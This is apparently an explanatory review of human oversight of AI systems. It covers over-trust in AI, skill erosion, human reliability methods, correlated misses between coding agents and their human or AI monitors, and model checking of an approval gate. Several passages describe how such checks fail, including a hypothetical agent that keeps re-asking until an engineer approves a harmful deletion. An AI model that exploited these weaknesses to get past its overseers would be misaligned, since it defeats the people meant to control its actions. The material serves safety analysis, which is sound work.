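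Yin and colleagues report that their method cuts the labelling budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. These figures come from simulated workers who follow the assumed formulas exactly, so they don't show how real people respond to the bonus.

### Misjudging the AI

A worker's effort also depends on how good she thinks the AI is. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to the AI and check the result, or hand it over unchecked. If she finds an error, she redoes the task.

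In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more to her than failure, so she loses an average of 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points by handing the task over unchecked. If she is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile, she does the task herself when it takes less than 1.4 points of effort, and otherwise delegates it unchecked. A tiny change in how tedious the task is can therefore switch her from doing all of the work to checking none of it. The switch becomes gradual if each further bit of delegation reduces her payoff by more than the last. Her employer has more at stake, because delegation loses it 2.6 points through the lower success rate and it regains only about 0.4 from the effort she saves.

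A better AI can make the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the worker delegates any task that would take her more than 0.7 points of effort. She used to do a task that takes 1 point of effort herself, with a 75% chance of success, but now she delegates it and the chance drops to 70%.

All of this happens when she judges the AI correctly. If its success rate is 65% but she believes it is 74%, she delegates every task that costs her more than 0.14 points. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI widens the range of workers whose results get worse. Underestimating it leads more people to work by hand, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI.

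Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, she matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI's help, she did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. These results are consistent with a worker giving up some accuracy to save effort, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the paper doesn't present the example as a test.

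*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) studies how long a worker reviews each project when longer reviews leave time for fewer projects. Each project takes a fixed time to set up, then the AI attempts it and the worker reviews the result. An hour of review fixes about 63% of the projects that the AI got wrong. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 40-hour week with one hour of setup per project.

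| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Review per project | Successful projects per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 hours | 12.7 |
| 18% | 33% | 0.53 hours | 13.5 |
| 29% | 50% | None | 11.7 |
| 29% | 29% | 0.61 hours | 15.3 |
| 29% | 0% | 1.15 hours | 14.4 |

A worker who overestimates the AI does worse with the 29% system than with the 18% system, and worse than with no AI, because she stops reviewing too soon. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. Underestimating the AI only slows the gains. In the table, even a worker who thinks the AI never succeeds does better than one who thinks it succeeds half the time.

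The model suits ordinary production better than safety, because it assumes that a failed project earns nothing but does no damage. If setup takes an hour, even a worker who judges the AI correctly would stop reviewing once it succeeds half the time. An engineer who could lose last year's invoices if the AI fails should keep reviewing for much longer.

Experience may not correct these beliefs quickly. Qi and Wang note that AI systems change every few months and that people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice. They also cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time.

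### Skill as a stock

A worker who lets the AI do the job may later be less able to check it or take over. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat skill as a stock that practice builds and disuse erodes. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses their equation to calculate how much practice a profession needs. For a worker who is less skilled than the AI,

next period's skill = s + (α − s)(1 − π)[φπh − γ(1 − h)]

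- s is her skill, the share of tasks she would complete correctly without help.
- α is the same share for the AI when it is working.
- π is the AI's failure rate.
- h is the share of cases in which she works through the problem instead of just approving the AI's output.
- φ is the rate at which she learns from engaged work.
- γ is the rate at which her skill erodes when she isn't engaged.

The term φπh is learning. It contains π because the model treats AI failures as the occasions on which she learns. The term γ(1 − h) is erosion. The factors in front of the square brackets are positive, so her skill holds steady or grows if φπh is at least γ(1 − h). Solving for h gives the minimum share of engaged work:

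h = γ/(φπ + γ)

With γ = 0.05 and φ = 0.5, she has to work through at least 50% of cases if the AI fails 10% of the time, and 91% if it fails 1% of the time. A more reliable AI gives her fewer failures to learn from, so she has to work through a larger share of cases. Bauer's own estimates of the erosion rate are much higher. For radiologists, with γ = 0.45, φ = 0.40 and a failure rate of 10%, the minimum is 92%.

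The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from failures. A radiologist who works through a scan and then finds that the AI agrees has presumably practised something. Bauer considers this case by letting a correct output teach a fraction κ of what a failure teaches, which changes the minimum to γ/(φ[κ + π(1 − κ)] + γ). With γ and φ as before:

| What a correct output teaches, relative to a failure (κ) | Minimum share at 10% failures | Minimum share at 1% failures |
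|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | 50% | 91% |
| A tenth (0.1) | 34% | 48% |
| Half (0.5) | 15% | 17% |
| The same (1) | 9% | 9% |

The minimum rises with reliability unless κ is exactly 1, but at κ = 0.5 the increase is too small to matter much. Bauer argues that κ is probably close to zero, citing the mammogram experiment in which inexperienced readers mostly accepted wrong suggestions. But that experiment measured how people responded to bad advice in one sitting, so it doesn't show what they would learn from checking good advice over months. Nobody seems to have measured κ directly, and Bauer calls it the most valuable parameter to estimate.

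The equation also can't describe an expert who starts out better than the AI and gets worse through disuse, because Singh and colleagues assume that anyone at least as skilled as the AI keeps her skill however little she practises.

Even if workers need more practice as the AI improves, their employer has less reason to provide it. In the model, practice lowers current output because the AI does the work better, and an employer whose workers can't leave benefits from their practice only when the AI later fails. Singh and colleagues show that this employer provides less practice as it expects failures to become rarer. Competition for staff can give employers more reason to provide practice, since workers may prefer jobs that build their skills, but it may also discourage employers from training people who will leave.

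The person who decides how AI is used may also leave before the loss of skill matters. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes a model by Caosun and Aral in which AI leaves workers worse off over their careers when the decision-maker has a shorter time horizon than the workers. It argues that organisations face the same problem, because a manager's accounts show the savings on wages but not the lost skill. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, also find that more AI assistance can reduce productivity when skill depends on how people work.

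### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors at several centres began using it. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, although each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures. But researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall, as Bauer notes, and the paper has a published correction. The study was observational, and the share would also fall if fewer patients had adenomas.

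Singh and colleagues describe two other studies, from 2025 and 2026. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but after losing access they scored below classmates who had never had it. Programmers who used AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. The programming result is the most relevant to an engineer who oversees a coding agent, because she would find its mistakes by reading code. In both studies, though, people were learning something new, so they may have failed to gain a skill, whereas the doctors appear to have lost one they had.

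In a 2026 survey by Boston Consulting Group, about half of business leaders said they already saw skills declining, and more than 60% expected a real threat within three to five years. This shows how widespread the worry is, but not how much skill anyone has lost. None of these studies varied how often the AI failed, so they don't test the claim that people need more practice as the AI becomes more reliable.

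Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents itself weakens the abilities needed for oversight. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, so it supports the claim only indirectly. They also warn that developers may train later systems on the responses of people whose judgement has already declined, creating a feedback loop.

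Employers can require workers to practise without AI. Singh and colleagues list periods of work without AI, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone gets access to it, and rules that people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Planting errors for workers to find might also help. If a worker learns as much from a planted error as from a real one, raising the failure rate she encounters from 1% to 10% would cut the minimum share of engaged work from 91% to 50%.

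## Error probabilities and the dependence between checks

Fatigue, weak incentives and lost skill can each cause the engineer to miss a dangerous request. Anyone deciding whether her employer can rely on her has to combine these causes into one number, the human error probability, which is the chance that she fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Engineers developed the methods for estimating it, known as human reliability analysis, largely for nuclear power plants, where a risk model has to include the operators as well as the pumps and valves.

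Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the best-known early method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). An analyst splits a job into small tasks, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, and gives each a base error probability. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as time pressure or poor training, and puts the results into a larger model of the plant. That model may be a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or an event tree, which works forwards from a first fault through each defence that might hold or fail.

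### SPAR-H step by step

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use SPAR-H, a simpler descendant of THERP. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) divides the method into five steps.

The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting a signal to deciding what to do, and has a base error probability of 0.01. Action covers carrying out the decision and has a base probability of 0.001, which comes from error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button. Whaley and colleagues advise including both by default, because people rarely act without some thought.

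The second step is to rate eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is above 1 if the condition makes errors more likely. Available time is rated relative to the time the task needs. An analyst who doesn't know enough to rate a factor gives it the multiplier for normal conditions. An organisation that knows nothing about how its overseers work therefore gets the same result as one that has confirmed that conditions are normal.

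In the third step, the analyst multiplies each base probability by its factors. If D is the resulting probability of failure in diagnosis and A is the one for action, the chance of failing at one or both is D + A − DA. The fourth step adjusts for dependence on earlier failures, and the fifth sets a minimum value so that favourable ratings can't produce an implausibly small probability.

Suppose an AI monitor alerts the engineer that the coding agent is about to delete "old exports". She has to notice the alert, diagnose the problem and stop the agent. SPAR-H normally treats noticing as part of diagnosis, but separating the two shows where she is likely to fail. The numbers in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured these values for this job.

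| Task | Base error probability | Conditions | Multiplier | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 0.01 | It appears in a crowded chat channel | 10 | 0.1 |
| Diagnose the problem | 0.01 | She has barely enough time (10) and is under stress (2) | 20 | 0.2 |
| Stop the agent | 0.001 | She has never used the stop command | 5 | 0.005 |

The probability that she gets all three right, as she must to succeed, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.995, or about 72%. She fails 28% of the time, compared with 2% under normal conditions. If the agent waited longer and the time factor fell to 1, she would fail 12% of the time. Moving the alert out of the crowded channel instead would only reduce her failure rate to 21%, and practice with the stop command would barely change it, so an employer with money for one improvement should give her more time.

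An event tree combines the engineer's probability of failure, 0.28, with those of the other checks. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent attempts five dangerous deletions a year, the monitor raises an alert for 90% of them, and backups fail 10% of the time. The company loses data if the backup fails and either the monitor or the engineer has also failed. This happens 5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.28) × 0.1 ≈ 0.18 times a year, or about once every six years.

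Multiplying probabilities breaks down when several conditions are bad. If a confusing interface added another factor of 10 to the diagnosis, the engineer's error probability would be 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible. For such cases Whaley and colleagues give a corrected formula, where p is the base probability and M the combined multiplier:

corrected probability = pM / (p(M − 1) + 1)

The corrected formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, and gives 67% here. If an analyst uses it only when the simple product exceeds 1, a multiplier of 90 gives a 90% chance of failure while a multiplier of 200 gives 67%, so worse conditions appear to make the engineer more reliable. Using the corrected formula throughout avoids this.

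Other methods describe the task or its context differently. In HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), the analyst starts from a short list of generic task types and judges how much of each adverse condition's maximum multiplier applies. In CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), the analyst judges from the overall context how much control the person has over the situation, and each degree of control has its own range of error probabilities. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, separates failures of detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. This suits the engineer's job fairly well, since it distinguishes an alert she never saw from one she understood but couldn't act on because another team runs the agent.

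### Two reviewers who make the same mistake

An employer might ask a second engineer to review every request. If each engineer misses 1% of faults and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of faults get past both. But the engineers may share a false belief about backups, which would make them more likely to miss the same faults. Dependence is the degree to which one check's failure makes another's more likely.

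THERP has five levels of dependence. In the formulas below, k is the error probability the second reviewer would have if she were independent of the first. The 1% miss rate is illustrative.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Value at k = 1% | Faults both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 15% | 0.15% |
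| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Even low dependence makes joint misses six times as common as they would be under independence. It also means that a second reviewer, however skilled, can't reduce missed faults by more than a factor of 20, because the low-dependence formula approaches 1/20 as k approaches zero. The limit is a factor of seven at moderate dependence and two at high dependence.

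*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that all five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)k, where a is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. This is the same as if the second reviewer copied the first one's failure in a share a of cases and judged independently in the rest. Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for these percentages. Their handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years.

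Yang and Park propose estimating a from experiments. If w people fail the first task and m of them also fail the second, then

a = (m/w − k)/(1 − k)

They applied this to students who started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of tasks, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, which would make THERP's low and moderate levels too optimistic. The evidence is weak because each estimate comes from 12 to 16 students, only one or two of whom failed both tasks. All eight pairs had at least one joint failure, and any pair without one would have given an estimate of zero.

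The value of k, the independent error probability on the second task, is a bigger problem. Yang and Park took 0.001 from SPAR-H, but their students failed the first task in each pair between 6% and 33% of the time. For one pair, they estimate a at 25%. If k were 20%, that estimate would fall to about 6%. Much of the apparent dependence may therefore come from students who were bad at the tasks. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary and are collecting more data.

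### Choosing a level of dependence

An analyst without data has to judge how strongly two failures are connected. Whaley and colleagues think that dependence between larger tasks comes from a mindset, in which a person forms a wrong picture of the situation and keeps it. This is more likely when feedback is missing or misleading, or when the situation closely resembles one that happens often. Such conditions help the engineer's false belief about backups persist, because nothing contradicts it and a dangerous deletion looks like the dozens of harmless ones she has approved. New information from any source can break the dependence if it corrects her picture, so a warning that the folder has no backup might protect against both reviewers' errors.

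THERP and SPAR-H use different default assumptions when evidence is lacking. In THERP, an analyst has to justify treating two small tasks as independent. Whaley and colleagues tell SPAR-H analysts to justify dependence instead, because they apply the method to larger events whose many tasks give people more opportunities to notice a mistake in between. Two people who review the same request on the same screen within minutes of each other are closer to THERP's case, so dependence seems the safer assumption.

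SPAR-H also has a rule for people who check an operator's work while standing beside her. A second checker has at least moderate dependence on the earlier failures, and a third has at least high dependence, unless the analyst documents a good reason for less. A third checker can therefore at best halve the remaining errors. Whaley and colleagues expect dependence when the operator and checker know and trust each other and the check doesn't use a form. A colleague who glances at the engineer's approval and adds her own is checking under much the same conditions.

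Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single cause disables several components meant to back each other up. For example, a plant's two pumps may both stop because the same technician fitted them wrongly. The beta-factor model assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the backups at once. The model can also be applied to human reviewers. If two reviewers each miss 1% of faults and β is set at 10% for illustration, shared causes alone make both of them miss 0.1% of faults, ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

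If the analyst knows the shared cause, she can model it directly. A confusing screen that both reviewers use should raise each reviewer's error probability. In a newer model from the NRC, the analyst also traces how the first failure changes the context of later tasks. For example, once the first engineer approves a deletion, the second may see the request marked as approved, which gives her a reason to read it less carefully.

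### A person beside an AI monitor

Safety engineers often describe layers of checks with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each layer is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies the model to a laboratory worker and an AI system that both look for hazards. Zhou and colleagues had judged current AI models unsafe for laboratory use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues in response that a monitor with that accuracy can still be valuable if it catches hazards the person misses.

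In Radpour's illustrative example, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, 20% get past both, and the AI has added nothing. We can't work out the true figure from the two miss rates alone, only that it lies between 0% and 20%.

Some failures are more likely to overlap than others. An AI monitor doesn't get tired, so it may well catch a hazard that an engineer missed because she was exhausted. But if information about a backup is in a tool that neither of them can see, both are likely to miss the problem.

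The result can even be worse than 20%, because the monitor may change how the person works. If she looks only at what it flags, she will miss at least the 30% of hazards that it misses, which is more than she would have missed alone. Radpour recognises uncritical deference as the most dangerous case, but maintains, without measuring it, that the AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention when the AI only advises or audits.

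Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, gives reasons to doubt that checks fail independently. In several clinical studies that Stein cites, doctors who began with the right answer changed it to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Stein also cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that automation had failed to flag. Adding a second human reviewer may therefore help little if both reviewers rely on the same monitor.

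### The coincident-failure ratio

Checks can fail together even when the checkers work independently, because some cases are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software in 1985. Knight and Leveson then found that 27 programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that write code and to the people or systems that check that code.

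For a job x, let b(x) be the chance that the builder introduces a fault and t(x) the chance that the checker misses it. If the builder and checker fail independently on each particular job, the share of outputs that are faulty and get through is the average of b(x)t(x), which equals

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the jobs on which the builder errs most are also the jobs on which the checker misses most. Suppose half of a coding agent's jobs are routine and half are unusual. The agent makes a fault in 2% of routine jobs and 18% of unusual ones, and the engineer who checks its work misses 5% of faults in routine jobs and 35% in unusual ones. Averaged over all jobs, the agent's error rate is 10% and the engineer's miss rate is 20%. Multiplying these averages gives a prediction that 2% of outputs will be faulty and get past her. The true figure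 is 3.2%, almost all of it from unusual jobs.

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, ρ, compares the actual figure with the prediction:

ρ = share of outputs that are faulty and escape / (builder's fault rate × checker's miss rate)

Here the ratio is 3.2/2 = 1.6. A value of 1 indicates independence, and a value above 1 means that the builder and checker tend to fail on the same jobs. A value below 1 is possible if the checker is especially good at what the builder finds hard.

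To estimate the ratio ρ, an organisation needs a set of jobs with known faults. It measures the agent's fault rate and the escape rate on the agent's own work. It measures the checker's miss rate on seeded errors from another source, because the agent's own faults might be the ones she tends to miss. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 outputs are faulty and the checker passes 40 of those, but she misses only 20 of 100 seeded errors. The escape rate is then 0.04, and ρ = 0.04/(0.1 × 0.2) = 2. The agent's fault rate cancels out, so ρ is the checker's miss rate on the agent's faults (40%) divided by her miss rate on the seeded errors (20%).

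Even with 200 faults, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.2. If the engineer missed only 1% of seeded faults, the organisation would need to seed thousands to estimate the ratio well. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model changes and reporting it separately for each kind of fault, since a checker may share the builder's weaknesses in one area but not another.

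A high ratio could mean that the engineer shares a false assumption with the agent, or only that the agent's faults are subtler than the seeded ones. A different reviewer would help in the first case but might do no better in the second. Testing several reviewers on the same faults would help distinguish these explanations. The measured ratio will also be too low if the faults that nobody finds are those the engineer is most likely to miss.

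The same calculation works for two checkers, but a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean a safer pair, because the maximum ratio depends on the miss rates. For the two reviewers who each miss 1% of faults, THERP's low dependence gives a ratio of about 6. For a person who misses 20% and an AI that misses 30%, the ratio can't exceed 3.3, even if the AI misses every fault the person misses.

Ghanem expects an AI checker to share the builder's blind spots if both come from similar models or training data, and points to early evidence from AI-written programs. In one cited experiment, Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs from different models by majority vote and got less than half the improvement that independent errors would have given. A monitor from another company may therefore help less than its users hope.

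Human reviewers and AI models learn differently, so Ghanem expects less overlap between their errors. This advantage may disappear if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first. Ghanem suggests having the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the verdict, and predicts that this lowers the ratio. The prediction is plausible, but Ghanem only proposes the experiment and does not run it.

### Three objections and the replies

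Critics call error probabilities guesses, with some justification. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* acknowledges that the method's documentation doesn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and tries to fill that gap. Most of them come from THERP, whose dependence levels have no documented basis. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and continuing reliance on expert judgement among the field's main problems.

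Practitioners reply that people have to make staffing and design decisions without perfect data, and that an explicit guess is easier to examine and correct than a hidden one. Leaving out human error amounts to guessing that it is zero. Practitioners are also collecting more data, including from simulators that can test the methods' predictions. Rough numbers can be enough to rank remedies, as with the engineer who needs more time rather than a better stop button. But that ranking depends on the multipliers in the table. If a crowded channel raised her chance of missing the alert thirtyfold instead of tenfold, fixing the channel would become the better remedy.

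Another objection is that multipliers can't capture context. Short deadlines cause stress, so an analyst who multiplies by 10 for time and by 2 for stress may count one problem twice. Whaley and colleagues warn against this and advise penalising only the main influence, unless each factor has a separate effect. Takao, Takeda and Kitada (2022), in *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers*, study how correlations between factors affect SPAR-H's multipliers. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to examine the technical basis for how IDHEAS-ECA combines its factors.

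These refinements don't fully answer the objection. Whaley and colleagues expect analysts to understand the situation in detail before choosing multipliers, and allow them to depart from the standard dependence table if they document why. That makes the result more sensitive to context but also more dependent on the analyst. SPAR-H doesn't help analysts find possible failures, because it starts from one already identified, and its multipliers can't make up for an unplanned condition.

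Another criticism is that the word "error" directs attention to the last person involved. Xiao and colleagues report that estimates of the share of accidents due to human failure range from 50% to 90% across industries, but warn that the label tends to hide the underlying causes. An investigator who writes "the engineer approved the deletion" may never ask why the screen didn't show the backup status.

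Human reliability methods do consider more than the individual. Most of SPAR-H's factors describe the job or the organisation, including its procedures, interface and management. In the alert example, her employer could improve every condition in the table. But the final figure is still her error probability, and a manager who sees only that number may replace her instead of the chat channel.

### How far the methods have reached AI oversight

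Most applications to AI oversight are still proposals. Stein treats automation bias as a human reliability problem for nuclear regulators who use AI to review safety documents, but gives no error probabilities and notes that there is little direct evidence from such reviews. Radpour's calculation uses assumed accuracies, and Ghanem defines a measurement but reports no results.

The existing numbers may also transfer badly to AI oversight. SPAR-H's base values suit trained operators in a control room with instruments and written procedures, and many overseers of AI agents have none of these. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers missed 86% of them. The corrected formula would need a combined multiplier of more than 600 to get from SPAR-H's base of 1% for diagnosis to 86%. An analyst could reach that by rating several factors as very poor, but she would have known to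 do so only after seeing the result. SPAR-H also has no factor for an AI system that is usually right, or for one that explains a wrong action persuasively. An analyst would have to fit these into complexity, the interface or training, and decide how much they matter.

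## Formal verification with human mistakes included

An analyst who uses SPAR-H has to know in advance which failure to rate, whereas model checking searches for failures automatically. An engineer describes the system as a set of states, lists the steps that lead from one state to another, and writes down a condition that must never occur. A program then searches every state that the system can reach. If some sequence of steps leads to the forbidden condition, the program prints that sequence as a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, it has proved that the condition cannot occur in the model. The proof does not cover the actual system, a distinction that Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) draw in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*.

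A formal model of a system that people operate has to include those people. *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2012) describes three ways to do this. The simplest is to let the person do anything the interface accepts. This covers everything the interface allows, but it can be useless, because a pilot can always crash an aircraft and an engineer can always approve a dangerous deletion. The second is to model the person's goals, beliefs and perceptions, so that errors arise from their thinking. This helps explain errors, but it leaves out those with causes that nobody modelled. The third is to start from a model of how the person should do the task, which designers often write down when they plan displays and training. Such a model contains only correct behaviour, so errors have to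 be added to it.

### Writing down a task and breaking it

Bolton and colleagues use the Enhanced Operator Function Model, a language for describing tasks as trees. Activities divide into smaller activities and finally into single actions, such as pressing a key. Each activity can have conditions for when it may start, when it may repeat and when it is finished. The tree also specifies how an activity's parts are related, for example whether they must happen in order or whether the person does exactly one of them. The engineer's review would start when a request appears and consist of reading the request and then answering, by either approving or denying it. At any moment each activity or action is ready, executing or done, so a program can turn the tree into states and combine them with the machine's states.

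Bolton and colleagues generate errors using Erik Hollnagel's classification, which sorts them by what an observer would see. A person can omit an action, jump forwards or backwards in the task, repeat an action, or do something that isn't part of the plan. The program replaces every action in the tree with a small structure that allows the correct action, no action, a repetition or any other action available to the person. A counter limits the total number of errors. Several simple errors can combine into a more complex one, such as doing two steps in the wrong order. Hollnagel also lists actions that start or end too early or too late, but the method leaves these out because it doesn't represent clock time.

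An analyst who sorts errors by appearance doesn't need to know why they happen. The program therefore treats an engineer who hits "approve" by accident the same as one who approves because she believes in a backup that doesn't exist. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass instead generate errors from misapplied strategic knowledge, meaning the conditions a person uses to decide when to do something. This comes closer to modeling the second engineer, who follows the procedure but wrongly thinks the condition for approving is met.

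### A lethal dose after a corrected mistake

Bolton and colleagues tested their method on a model of a radiation therapy machine, loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode for shallow tissue and an X-ray mode, which needs about 100 times as much beam current. In X-ray mode, a metal spreader must be in place to weaken the beam. The safety property required that the beam never fire at X-ray power while the spreader is out of place.

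With no errors allowed, the program searched 1,648 states in under a second and found the model safe. With one error allowed, it found a counterexample after 44 seconds:

1. The operator wants electron mode but presses "X" instead of "E". The spreader moves into place and the power goes to the X-ray level.
2. She sees the wrong treatment data, goes back and presses "E". The spreader moves out, but the power takes a while to change.
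3. She confirms the correct data, waits until the machine shows that the beam is ready, and fires. The power is still at the X-ray level.

The operator's only error was the first key press, which she noticed and corrected, so an analyst estimating error probabilities might well have counted it as harmless. The fault is in the machine, which shows that the beam is ready before the power has changed. Bolton and colleagues altered the model to prevent this and repeated the search, which covered 114,708 states and found no violation. The property also held with two, three and four errors.

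The property forbids only X-rays without the spreader, so even in the corrected model, an operator who makes enough errors can give X-rays to a patient who needed electrons. The Therac-25's faults were well known by 2012. The example therefore shows that the method can reproduce a hazard like the real one, but it doesn't show that analysts would have thought to model the delay in the power before anyone died.

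The number of states in such a search grows roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. For a task of only two actions, with eight errors allowed and 16 actions available to the person, the program ran out of memory on a computer with 16 GB. Bolton and colleagues therefore suggest starting with one error and adding more for as long as the computer can complete the search.

Many of the generated errors are also ones that few people would make, so analysts may spend time on counterexamples that hardly matter. The program abandons any sequence in which the task model contains no next action for the person. A real operator might then restart the task or improvise, and the search would miss a dangerous improvisation.

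Simulation avoids some of the computation by sampling sequences instead of searching them all. In *A Method to Derive Human Integration Requirements for Complex Systems*, Westenhaver (2025) simulated an operator's tasks and displays for an uncrewed aircraft, with traffic conflicts and system faults at random times. At some moments in the simulation, a task needed information or controls that were not available together. These problems did not recur after a redesign, but a run without problems doesn't prove that the design has none, and Westenhaver has yet to compare the predictions with real data.

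### A small approval gate

The engineer's approval gate is small enough to search by hand. The agent asks to delete a folder, which is either needed or junk. The gate has five states: request, read, approve, deny and time-out. With two kinds of folder, this makes ten combinations. The agent deletes the folder after "approve" and keeps it after "deny" or "time-out". The safety property is that the agent never deletes a needed folder.

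After a request, the engineer either reads it or runs out of time. Assuming that reading tells her which kind of folder it is, she then approves the deletion of a junk folder and denies the deletion of a needed one, unless time runs out first. These steps can reach eight of the ten combinations. The property holds because they cannot reach the other two, which are approving the deletion of a needed folder and denying the deletion of a junk one.

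| Version of the gate | Combinations reached | Can the agent delete a needed folder? | Shortest path to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| She follows every step, and a time-out keeps the folder | 8 | No | – |
| She may answer without reading | 10 | Yes | Request, approve |
| She follows every step, but a time-out counts as approval | 8 | Yes | Request, time-out |

In the last version, the agent can delete the folder even if the engineer makes no wrong decision. A modeller who assumed an ideal overseer would have had no reason to include the time-out state and would have declared this gate safe.

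Her employer might respond to the skipped reading by disabling the "approve" button until she opens the request. This removes the step from "request" straight to "approve", so the model passes the check again. But "read" in the model now means only that she opened the request, which she can do without reading it.

A slip is harder to remove. If an engineer can hit "approve" when she means "deny", one error is enough to delete a needed folder, however carefully she reads. Requiring a second engineer's approval means two errors are needed, but a false belief they share could cause both. We therefore can't infer how likely the harm is from a limit on the number of errors.

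### Adding probabilities

Probabilistic model checking addresses this by attaching a probability to each step. Suppose a request is dangerous. It times out 10% of the time. Otherwise the engineer approves it unread 20% of the time, and when she does read it, she wrongly approves it 5% of the time. If a time-out keeps the folder, the chance that the agent deletes it is

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 21.6%

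If a time-out counts as approval, the chance is 31.6%. A model in which every step has a probability is a Markov chain. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do this arithmetic for models too large to work out by hand.

A Markov decision process also includes choices without probabilities. The program considers every way of making those choices and reports the lowest and highest chance of harm. This is useful for an AI agent whose behaviour nobody can predict. Suppose the agent may ask again whenever it fails to get approval. In the worst case, it keeps asking. If the engineer is equally likely to err each time, five attempts give the agent a 1 − 0.784⁵ ≈ 70% chance of deleting the folder, and with unlimited attempts the chance approaches 100%. The engineer would probably recognise the request by the third attempt, but this bound still gives a designer a good reason to limit retries.

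The probabilities for the engineer's behavior may be uncertain too. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use Storm with ranges instead of exact probabilities. If we know only that she skips reading between 10% and 30% of the time, the chance of harm from a single request is between about 13% and 30%. These bounds still depend on the range being right and on the 5% and 10% figures.

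*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known application to a human operator. It plans routes for an uncrewed surveillance aircraft that flies itself between six waypoints. A human operator steers the camera, and at three of the waypoints she also chooses the next road to follow. Her chance of getting a good image depends on her skill and on her workload, which is low or high with equal probability. After a set number of images she is tired, and her chance of success drops by a fixed factor. Whenever an image is bad, the aircraft circles and she tries again. The combined model has about 60,000 states.

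In this model, the harm is flying through restricted zones, where the aircraft may be in danger or an adversary may detect it. In one mission, the operator gets a good image 90% of the time under low workload and 80% under high workload, before fatigue sets in. The fastest plan takes about 400 units of time and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. Avoiding the zones takes at least 1,040 units. The operator's habits in choosing roads affected this trade-off most, and fatigue seemed to matter less than skill.

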